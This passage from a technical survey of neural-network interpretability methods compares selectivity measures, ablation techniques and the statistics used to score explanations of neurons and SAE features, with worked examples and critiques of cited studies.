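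For some questions the mean is still the right quantity. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the total it adds over a set of inputs is proportional to its mean. In the example, the unit adds twice as much over class A as over class B. But its entire contribution over class A comes from one input, so the mean is a poor guide to how many predictions the unit affects.

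### Selectivity indices and Cohen's d

The mean activation difference is μ_A − μ_¬A, the unit's mean on inputs in class A minus its mean on all other inputs. Researchers use it to score explanations of units and to choose inputs for probes. It depends on the unit's scale, so doubling every activation doubles the difference. Two other measures use division to remove this dependence.

The class selectivity index divides by the sum of the means:

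(μ_max − μ_¬max) / (μ_max + μ_¬max)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean on the class where that mean is highest, and μ_¬max is its mean on the other classes. Morcos and colleagues used this index in their tests of single units in image classifiers. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, call it class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS. It depends only on the ratio of the two means. A ratio of 3 gives 0.5, and a ratio of about 32 gives 0.94. The index runs from 0 to 1 if activations can't be negative. If they can, it may take any value; for example, means of 1 and −0.9 give 19.

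Cohen's d divides the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances, weighted by group size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The table shows these measures for three invented units, with 1,000 inputs in class A and 1,000 outside it. The first and last units resemble examples that Gale and colleagues constructed to show how CCMAS can be misleading.

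| Unit | Mean difference | CCMAS | Cohen's d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on one input in A, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 10 on half of A, otherwise 0 | 5 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| About 0.9 on A and 0.8 elsewhere (standard deviation 0.01) | 0.1 | 0.06 | 10 | 1.00 |

CCMAS is at its maximum for a unit that responds to a single image, and near zero for one that separates the classes perfectly. Cohen's d does much better because a single spike inflates the standard deviation along with the mean. In the first row, d is √(2/n) however large the spike, where n is the number of inputs per class. But a spike can still hide a real difference. Suppose a unit is near 10 on class A and near 0 elsewhere. If one of 1,000 inputs outside A has an activation of 10,000, the mean outside A rises to 10 and d falls to about 0, while AUROC is still 0.999.

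### "Object detectors" in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues compared selectivity measures because earlier studies had used different ones and reached different conclusions about what single units do. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues asked people to label the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit of an image classifier. They called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its images shared a label. The Network Dissection project later identified detectors by intersection over union (IoU) instead.

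For the comparison, Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. The units looked very selective by CCMAS, with 1,487 of the 2,239 in the last hidden layer scoring above 0.9. But the hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, at 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 among the 100 images that activated it most. The top-scoring unit in the preceding layer had a CCMAS of 0.93 and a precision of 0.01.

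A unit can have a high CCMAS and low precision for a class because each class is a tiny part of the data. Suppose a unit's activation is 9.7 on all 700 images of a class. Of 700,000 other images, 1% have an activation of 30 and the rest have an activation of 0. The two means are 9.7 and 0.3, so CCMAS is 0.94. But 7,000 other images activate the unit more strongly than any image in the class, so precision among the 100 strongest activations is 0. Gale and colleagues point out that the many zeros strongly affect CCMAS by lowering the mean outside the class, whereas precision depends only on the strongest activations.

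A unit with a high CCMAS for one class can also have a high CCMAS for others. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but its highest precision for any class was 0.14, for orangutans. On average, the second-best class scored almost as high as the best (0.831 against 0.848 in the last hidden layer).

A unit's precision on the images that activate it most strongly can also be misleading. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 images showed monarch butterflies, so it counts as a butterfly detector under the 2015 rule. But the data contained 1,241 images of monarch butterflies, so recall at the top-60 threshold was 0.05, and 72 of those images did not activate the unit at all. No unit had recall above 0.08 at a threshold strict enough to exclude every image from other classes.

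That last test is very strict, because one mislabelled photograph at the top of the ranking would reduce recall to zero. A version that allowed 5% false alarms gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible.

Gale and colleagues also chose each unit's threshold to maximise informedness, which is recall minus the fraction of images from other classes on which the unit fires. The best unit, another butterfly unit, reached 0.91. They report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not butterflies, though an informedness of 0.91 with 1,241 butterflies implies at most 98%. Either percentage reflects the rarity of butterflies as much as the behaviour of the unit. A unit that fired on 99% of the butterflies and only 1% of the other images would still have a precision of 0.15.

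They then examined units in two other image classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. On average, images of buses activated these units more than other images did, but for every unit, fewer than 60 of the 100 images that activated it most showed buses. Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. They also acknowledged that how selective a detector must be is a matter of terminology, and that some units respond to features more common in one class than in others. Their results are strong evidence against calling a unit a detector based on CCMAS or its top images alone, but weaker evidence that the units carry little information about class.

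*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites an earlier version of the AlexNet study among the evidence that single-unit selectivity may matter less than people had thought. The paper concedes that the selectivity index, which Morcos had helped to introduce, is an imperfect measure of information. Leavitt and Morcos kept it partly because it is differentiable, so they could add it to the training objective and raise or lower selectivity.

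Leavitt and Morcos found that lowering class selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2% in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet. In one trained on CIFAR-10, cutting mean selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by around 2%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. So a high selectivity index may not be necessary for accuracy, even in networks that have one. However, they also describe a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing class-selective units reduced accuracy on specific classes, though not always on the class for which the unit was selective.

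### Reasoning features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually compare SAE feature activations on two kinds of text and select the features that differ most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features chosen this way respond to reasoning or only to the words that tend to accompany it. They compared 64-token excerpts of worked-out reasoning with excerpts of ordinary web text, took each feature's highest activation in each excerpt, and ranked the features by Cohen's d. Across 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the average d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

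Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded. For 248 of the features that didn't respond, they had a language model write counterexamples: non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

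To check whether this depended on Cohen's d, they repeated the analysis with AUROC and with a frequency ratio, for one layer of Gemma 3 4B on mathematical reasoning. The frequency ratio is the fraction of reasoning excerpts on which a feature fires divided by the fraction of other excerpts on which it fires, with 0.01 added to each fraction. All three rankings gave largely the same 100 features.

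| Ranking | Responded to inserted tokens | Did not respond | Genuine reasoning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| AUROC | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Frequency ratio | 96 | 4 | 0 |

The agreement is less surprising given that, whatever the ranking, a feature also needed a d of at least 0.3 and an AUROC of at least 0.6. In one combination with a different model, only 78 features appear in the results, presumably because no more passed. With so few features available, any ranking will produce a similar selection.

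The filter also excludes rare features, even very specific ones. Suppose a feature fires with constant strength on 10% of reasoning excerpts and never on other text. Its frequency ratio is 11 and its d is 0.47, but its AUROC is 0.55, so the filter removes it. A feature that fires on 90% of reasoning excerpts and 40% of the others has a ratio of 2.2, a d of 1.23 and an AUROC of 0.75. The frequency ratio therefore ranks the rare feature above the common one, while d and AUROC reverse that order. Taking the highest activation in each excerpt makes such disagreements less frequent, because a feature that fires independently on 1% of tokens is active in 47% of 64-token excerpts.

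The negative conclusion therefore holds under all three measures for features that fire fairly often, but the check doesn't cover rarer ones. The conclusion also depends on a strict definition of a reasoning feature, which excludes any feature that responds to typical reasoning phrases in other text. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could still be spread over many features, or mixed with these phrases in a single feature.

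### Replacing a unit's value

The measures so far describe when a unit is active. To test whether the model uses it, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its value and measuring how much the model's output changes. They have to choose the replacement, and there are several common options:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another input.
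- Peak, or modal, ablation uses the unit's most common value.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that damages the model's performance least.

How much the choice matters depends on the unit's distribution. Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum of its units, and we measure damage as the squared change in output. The table gives the average damage for a unit with weight 1.

| Replacement | Unit at 0 on 99% of inputs and 50 on 1% | Dimension near 180 (standard deviation 1) |
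|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | 32,401 |
| Mean | 24.75 | 1 |
| Peak | 25 | 1 |
| Resampled | 49.5 | 2 |

For the sparse unit, zero, mean and peak ablation are almost equivalent. For the dimension that stays near 180, zero ablation does severe damage, even though the dimension carries little information about the input. Resampling does twice the damage of mean ablation in both cases, because the replacement varies as much as the original. The mean is the optimal constant here only because we measure damage as the squared error of a linear output. If we measured absolute error, the median would be optimal. In a real model, the optimal constant has no simple formula.

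Mean ablation can erase a spike that always occurs at the same position. If a dimension is 400 on the first token of every 1,000-token text and about 0 elsewhere, its mean is about 0.4, so mean ablation would replace the 400 with 0.4. Using a separate mean for each token position would keep the spike, and the ablation would then test only the part of the activation that varies with the text.

### Peak and optimal constants

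*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed peak ablation after examining the distributions of units inside attention layers. Most had a single peak at zero, but one of the exceptions, in the language model RoBERTa, had two peaks, neither at zero. Peak ablation sorts a unit's activations into narrow bins and replaces the unit's activation with the centre of the fullest bin, so the result can depend on the bin width.

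They ablated randomly chosen attention units in four models and measured how often each model still gave the right answer. Resampling used activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text for the three language models, and from random pixels for the image model ViT. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the resampling figures are for the best variant.

| Model and share ablated | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
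|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 50% | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT, 50% | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 90% | 60.1 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| OPT 1.3B, 90% | 55.1 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

Peak ablation was usually best, but only by a small margin, as expected when most units have both their peak and mean near zero. The differences for ViT were not statistically significant. With 90% of RoBERTa's units ablated, peak ablation did worse than both mean and zero ablation. Resampling did badly in most cases, partly because random text is unlike anything the models normally process.

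*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why an ablation that does less damage gives a better measurement. Replacing a value deletes the information it carried about the input, and researchers want to measure the effect of that deletion. But the replacement can also introduce misleading information, for instance by making later layers respond as if the input were a different one, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information because none of their replacements depends on the current input, so if one does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing.

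Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that does the least damage. A random replacement that is independent of the input can't do better, because its expected damage is an average over the constants it draws from, and that average can't be lower than the damage of the best constant. Li and Janson find the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

They tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and Mary gave a drink to" with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So for a typical component, spoofing accounted for about two thirds of the apparent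 importance under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation.

The ranking of the components changed less. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Zero ablation was therefore the least reliable method for finding the most important components. Mean ablation and resampling were about equally good, although they caused very different amounts of damage.

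### Whether circuit findings survive a change of ablation

A circuit is a small part of a model that supposedly accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. To test a circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This replaces far more values than ablating a single unit, so the effects of spoofing can accumulate.

In Li and Janson's results for IOI, the best circuit with 1,000 connections under optimal ablation did 62% less damage than the best under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best under resampling. The ablation method also affected how a hand-made circuit compared with those found by an automated search. Under optimal ablation, the search found a circuit of the same size that did 29% less damage than the hand-made one. Under the other methods, it found smaller circuits that did 84–85% less. Li and Janson take this as evidence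 that earlier methods made the hand-made circuit look worse than it was. But the gap may also have narrowed because fitted constants improve poor circuits as well as good ones.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-evaluated the same hand-made circuit. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Resampling gave lower percentages than mean ablation, and ablating connections instead of whole components gave higher ones, in some versions well over 100%.

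The averaging method also affected the scores. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave much higher scores than dividing the circuit's average preference by the model's, because a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. Suppose that on each of 99 prompts the model's preference is 3 and the circuit's is 2.4, which is 80%. On one more prompt, the model's preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, which is 20,000%. The average percentage is 279%, but the ratio of the averages is 81%. The second figure describes the circuit far better, because the 20,000% comes from a prompt on which the model had almost no preference.

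The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, built to implement a known program, that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Three automated search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly when it was defined using the same ablation as the search. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In IOI, zero ablation also tests how the model predicts that a name should come next, while mean ablation takes this as given.

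Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much less sensitivity when they extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks were similar across examples of the same task, but ablating another task's circuit harmed performance about as much as ablating the task's own. Ablating circuits made of single neurons harmed their own task much more than other tasks, but few of the neurons recurred across examples.

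These results came from zero ablation, so Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation, using a separate mean for each token position. For circuits of heads and blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. The extra drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's stayed small, at 0.7 percentage points with zero ablation and 1.6 with mean ablation for one search method, and 5.4 and 6.9 for the other. Agreement was lower for neuron circuits, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80, but the conclusions still held.

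The two studies are compatible. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit and compared different circuits, so a bias common to all of them would largely cancel. They also measured accuracy, which changes only when the model's top answer does. Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit and measured what percentage of the behaviour remained, which depends directly on how much damage the replacement activations do.

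In the 2026 study, the method used to find the circuits mattered far more than the ablation used to test them. Among circuits of heads and blocks, those that the two search methods found for the same task had an IoU of only 0.23, while those that one method found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

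## Which statistics can score an explanation of a unit

Researchers usually explain a unit by describing in words what it responds to. An explanation such as "fires on pets" predicts that the unit will be active on inputs with pets and inactive on the rest. Researchers can test this by comparing the unit's activations across inputs with concept labels, which are 1 for inputs where the explanation applies and 0 for the others. Almost any statistic from the previous sections can serve as the score.

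EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of an SAE feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A good score should be clearly lower for both than for the correct explanation, but several popular scores barely change for one of them.

### Scores in use since 2017

Network Dissection scored explanations by IoU against pixels that people had labelled, which limited explanations to the concepts in the labelled dataset. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) removed this limit by using GPT-4 as the labeller. GPT-4 read excerpts in which a neuron was active and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation alone to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The score was the Pearson correlation between the guesses and the real activations.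 OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Most explanation scores were low. *Automated Interpretability*, Bau Lab's summary of OpenAI's work, reports an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. OpenAI also searched that layer for directions that maximised the score, and these averaged 0.718.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to SAE features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using Spearman correlation instead. Anthropic's model Claude predicted a feature's activation on 60 excerpts of nine tokens each. Thirty excerpts covered the feature's range of activation strengths, ten were random, and twenty showed its top tokens in other contexts. Pearson correlation gave almost identical results, and SAE features were easier to explain than neurons by both measures. This agreement is unsurprising because half the excerpts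 came from places where the feature was active, so silent tokens affected the ranks much less than they would in ordinary text.

AUROC became common in work on image models. INVERT, a labelling method from 2023, used it with labelled photographs. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) instead used generated images of the concept, and measured how reliably they activated the unit more than ordinary photographs did.

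For language models, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) introduced two tasks that require less compute than predicting every activation. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and judges whether an excerpt contains any token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers often summarise these judgements with AUROC too.

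### Removing and adding labels

By 2025, researchers were using many different scores, often without justifying their choice. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 of them with two tests. Each test starts from the best available explanation of a unit, whose labels c are 1 on m of n inputs, and makes the explanation worse in a known way:

- The missing-labels test makes it too narrow. Each label of 1 stays with probability ½ and otherwise becomes 0.
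- The extra-labels test makes it too broad. Every label of 1 stays, and each 0 becomes 1 with probability m/(n − m), which doubles the expected number of positive labels.

If s is the score and a the unit's activations, the change in score is

Δs = E[s(a, c′) − s(a, c)],

where c′ are the altered labels. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted a success for each unit whose score fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if it succeeded on more than 90% of units in both tests, for simulated and for real units.

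The simulated units were either on or off and matched their concepts perfectly. Their firing rates were 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The real units came from eight settings, including output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes such as wing colour, and the GPT-2 outputs that predict the 500 most common tokens.

The table gives success rates in per cent for 13 of the 18 measures. Precision and recall are as defined earlier, which is the reverse of the paper's usage. AUROC appears twice because the explanation can be used to predict whether the unit fires, or the activation to predict whether the concept is present. The paper calls these "AUC" and "inverse AUC".

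| Score | Labels removed, simulated | Labels removed, real | Labels added, simulated | Labels added, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 |
| AUPRC | 100 | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| F1 | 100 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| IoU | 100 | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Precision | 100 | 98.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 0 | 45.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| AUROC, explanation predicts firing | 100 | 95.0 | 60 | 59.2 |
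| AUROC, activation predicts concept | 60 | 52.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean activation difference | 60 | 59.8 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Accuracy | 60 | 23.8 | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| Spearman | 67.2 | 64.1 | 44.1 | 49.2 |
| Pearson, top-and-random sample | 100 | 87.8 | 43.6 | 60.3 |

Only the first five measures passed. Precision fails completely when labels are added, because extra labels can't reduce the fraction of a unit's firings that the explanation covers. This is a serious problem for the common practice of showing people a unit's top images and asking whether the explanation fits, because that practice measures only precision.

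The pass rule applies to averages over the eight settings. The project page of Oikarinen and colleagues describes it as 90% "in each setting", but three passing measures would fail that stricter rule. On the output neurons of a scene classifier, F1 and IoU detected missing labels for only 56.8% of units, and AUPRC for 84.4%. A strict firing threshold may be responsible. For example, if a unit counts as firing on 1 input and the concept is present on 100, including that one, F1 is 0.0198. Removing half the labels at random lowers it only to about 0.0196 on average.

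Random labels are a crude model of real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used real categories from a hierarchy of word meanings, for instance by replacing a class with the next broader one. The same five measures passed. AUROC with the explanation as predictor succeeded on 52% of units, up from 17% with random labels, probably because many real categories are more than twice as large as the classes they contain.

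### Why AUROC hardly moves

Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and the explanation applies to exactly those 100. Doubling the positive labels to 200 adds 100 false positives among the 9,900 silent tokens. With the explanation as predictor, each firing token ranks above 9,800 silent tokens and ties with the other 100. AUROC is therefore 1 − ½ × 100/9,900, or about 0.995, although the explanation is now wrong on half the tokens it applies to.

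| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pearson | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, explanation predicts firing | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| AUROC, activation predicts concept | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Mean difference (unit fires at 1) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

At a firing rate of 0.1%, doubling the labels lowers the same AUROC by only 0.0005, a tenth as much, while F1 still falls to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5. (For the 1% case, the paper lists a drop of 0.0077 for AUROC and 0.0051 for balanced accuracy. These should be equal for yes-or-no data, and the calculation above supports the smaller figure.)

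AUROC does fall, but the drop shrinks in proportion to the unit's firing rate, so a sufficiently rare unit will fail at any fixed cut-off. The cut-off of 0.001 is arguably arbitrary. When labels are added, lowering it to 0.0001 raises AUROC's success rate on the output neurons of one image classifier from 29% to 85%. In practice, though, sampling and labelling errors can easily hide an AUROC difference of even 0.005.

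The two versions of AUROC have opposite weaknesses, so combining them helps. Their harmonic mean passed both tests on simulated units at every firing rate. It also nearly always passed on real units, where its lowest success rate was 89%, on the missing-labels test for one set of hidden neurons.

AUROC with the activation as predictor is hardly affected when some examples of a concept are labeled as negatives, so it can't be used to detect whether an explanation is too narrow. This insensitivity can be useful when *CoSy* compares generated pictures of a concept with ordinary photographs, because some of the photographs will also contain the concept but count as negatives.

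### Units whose function is known

Passing both tests shows only that a score falls when an explanation gets worse. To test whether scores can be used to identify the right explanation, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with a known function, such as an image classifier's output neuron for one class. They scored every combination of unit and concept, then used AUPRC to measure how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, because nearly all pairs are incorrect. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pair outscores every incorrect one.

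Pearson correlation had the highest average (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), and F1 and IoU (both 0.814). The two AUROCs averaged 0.765 and 0.757, and Spearman correlation only 0.085. According to the caption, these are averages over eight settings, but the individual results cover ten.

Precision's score depended heavily on the candidate concepts. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, it scored 0.999, about as well as Pearson. After Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories and matching units, precision fell to 0.083 and Pearson only to 0.940. "Animal" is true of everything that activates a "goldfish" neuron, so precision can't distinguish the two explanations.

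AUPRC scored higher than Pearson in all three image-classifier settings where a vision model supplied the labels (0.987 vs. 0.974, 0.751 vs. 0.703, and 0.867 vs. 0.833). These settings are closer to normal practice, because most real explanations have no human labels to compare against. Overall, the results support Pearson and AUPRC over the alternatives, but are weak evidence for choosing between the two.

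### Spearman and tied labels

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute Spearman's very low score of 0.085 to the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, because those inputs largely determine the ranks. This is a real problem, but it can't fully explain the score.

In the setting with 1,000 ImageNet classes, each concept is present in 0.1% of images, so Spearman's ceiling is the same for every pair. Spearman with mean ranks for ties would therefore order all the pairs the same way as AUROC with the activation as predictor. But in this setting that AUROC scored 0.94, and Spearman scored 0.002.

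The likely cause is that the software gave tied labels different ranks. If it broke ties at random, a perfect detector for a class that appears in a fraction p of images would have a ρ of 3p(1−p), or about 0.003 when p is 0.1%. In a sample of 50,000 images, chance produces correlations of around 0.0045, so the correct pairs would be impossible to find.

The results on simulated units also suggest that ties were broken at random. The units and their labels take only two values, so Spearman correlation with mean ranks for ties equals Pearson correlation and should have passed both tests. At a firing rate of 1%, removing half the labels would lower the rescaled score by 0.0074 if ties were broken at random, and the paper lists a drop of 0.0079.

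So the experiment is good evidence against Spearman with arbitrary tie-breaking, which is easy to use by accident, but it provides little evidence about Spearman with mean ranks. Spearman with mean ranks would still have been worse than Pearson on the ImageNet classes, at 0.94 against 0.9998.

### Top-and-random sampling

Pearson correlation passed both tests when Oikarinen and colleagues used all the inputs, but failed with the kind of sample OpenAI had used to calculate its scores, which mixes the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly with random excerpts. This top-and-random sampling takes little compute, and it ensures that the sample contains some activations even if the unit fires very rarely.

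However, sampling top-activating and random inputs often misses that an explanation is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. If extra labels cover 1% of inputs, the 25 random inputs include at least one of them only 22% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵). In the other 78% of samples, the score is the same as for the correct explanation. The measured success rate was 22.6% at a firing rate of 1% and 2.7% at 0.1%.

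A poor explanation can therefore get a very high score. Suppose a unit fires with constant strength on one token in 1,000, and its explanation applies to all of those tokens and to 1% of the others. In a sample of 25 firings and 25 random tokens, Pearson's r will usually be 1, and a single false positive lowers it only to 0.96. Over the whole text, r is 0.30 and F1 is 0.17, because about ten out of every eleven tokens that fit the explanation don't activate the unit.

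In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that OpenAI had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all text about a concept and on nothing else. They checked whether the neuron fired on generated text about the concept, and whether existing text that activated the neuron was about the concept, then combined the two results into an F1 score. Even the explanations to which OpenAI's method assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

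Oikarinen and colleagues argue that top-and-random sampling explains why these explanations had high correlations but low F1 scores. This is plausible, though they did not rescore the same explanations on a random sample. Some of the gap could also come from the generated text, which may differ from the text used for the correlations, or from the threshold that F1 requires. OpenAI's optimised directions averaged 0.718, also under top-and-random sampling, so the search could have favoured directions whose explanations are too broad.

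Weighting each example by how common its kind is in ordinary text can correct the bias. When Bricken and colleagues tried this, many of their SAE features scored close to zero. Their features typically fired on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million, so nearly all the weight went to the random excerpts. They objected that even a small rate of false positives greatly lowers the weighted score, and that a model can score well by almost always predicting zero.

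The first objection is right about how a score for ordinary text should behave. In the example above, the weighted correlation would be about 0.30, which fairly measures how well the explanation predicts the unit. But a weighted score based on ten short random excerpts will be very noisy. The twenty excerpts with top tokens in other contexts were probably a better safeguard, because they are where a too-broad explanation such as "the word 'stop'" fails. A purely random sample would rarely include such cases.

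### Extreme activations and non-zero means

The experiment on units of known function doesn't show whether Pearson correlation would still have performed best if some units had massive activations. It used activations after the final softmax or sigmoid function, which limits them to between 0 and 1, while residual-stream dimensions have no such limit.

The earlier detector has an activation of 10 on the 100 concept tokens among 10,000 and standard normal noise elsewhere, and its correlation with the correct explanation is 0.71. If one token without the concept has an activation of 1,000, the correlation falls to 0.10. An explanation that applies to the spike and to 99 random tokens also scores 0.10, so Pearson correlation no longer separates the right explanation from a nearly random one. F1 with a threshold of 5 would be 0.995 for the right explanation and about 0.02 for the other.

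This does not contradict the tests, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient. Pearson correlation is a sensible default for units with bounded activations or rare firings of similar strength. For units with spikes, one has to either remove the known spike tokens before computing it or use F1 or AUPRC, which both binarize the unit's activations.

Cosine similarity is also sensitive to adding a constant to every activation, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it despite its high scores. When they added 1 to every activation of the units that detect bird attributes, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04 (the paper's text gives different figures, but an equally large fall), and no other measure changed. Adding a constant changes nothing important about a unit, since the next layer can subtract it.

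Cosine similarity is safe for scoring explanations of SAE features that are usually zero, but not of residual-stream dimensions with a large average activation, because it doesn't subtract the mean. If a unit's activation is 2 on the 1% of inputs with a concept and 1 on all others, its cosine similarity is 0.20 with the correct labels and 0.995 with the labels from an explanation that applies to every input, such as "any text". Pearson correlation subtracts the means first, so it gives the correct explanation a score of 1 and is undefined for "any text".

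### The cost of labels and the effect of errors

Scores that change when extra positive labels are added also change when labels are wrong. Suppose a unit perfectly detects a concept that occurs in 0.1% of inputs, but the labeller is wrong 1% of the time. The labels will contain about ten false positives for every true one, and the Pearson correlation will be 0.30 instead of 1. AUROC with the labels as predictor will still be 0.99. Pearson correlation's sensitivity to extra labels helps when the labels are clean, but it can be a disadvantage when labelling errors are more common than the concept.

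Oikarinen's group ran into this problem when planning a study with human raters. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) estimates that having three people label a whole dataset would cost about $600 for one unit and one explanation, and warns that even a small error rate can ruin a correlation. A later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026), reduced the cost to about $2.20 by using three raters and only 180 inputs per unit. The expected error in the correlation was still around 20–25%, depending on how the ratings were combined. That is accurate enough to compare methods over many units, but not to choose between two similar explanations of one unit.

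### Scoring features rather than explanations

In most evaluations of SAE features, a language model still writes an explanation and then uses it to predict where the feature fires. A feature can score high just because it is simple. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The AUROC for fuzzing was similar for the trained and random models in many settings, especially with the larger models. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance.

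The features of the random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues write that the Anthropic study had found a clear difference between trained and random models. The study's human ratings did show one, but its median automated score was higher for the random model, also because of single-token features. A better correlation coefficient would not fix this, since these explanations do predict when the features fire. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting a random model's scores alongside the trained model's.

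Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, score a feature without explaining it. They show a person or a language model four excerpts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 features, people were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% for the strongest activations. The Spearman rank correlation between people's scores and Claude Sonnet 3.5's was 0.83. Spearman is a reasonable choice here because the accuracies are bounded and few are tied.

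Asking raters to pick out the odd excerpt avoids penalising a feature because a language model described it badly. But the odd excerpt comes from text that activates other features, so it is usually about something else. A rater could score 100% on the "stop" feature without noticing that it fires only after "don't" or "won't". The task measures how much a feature's firings have in common, but gives little information about similar text on which the feature does not fire.

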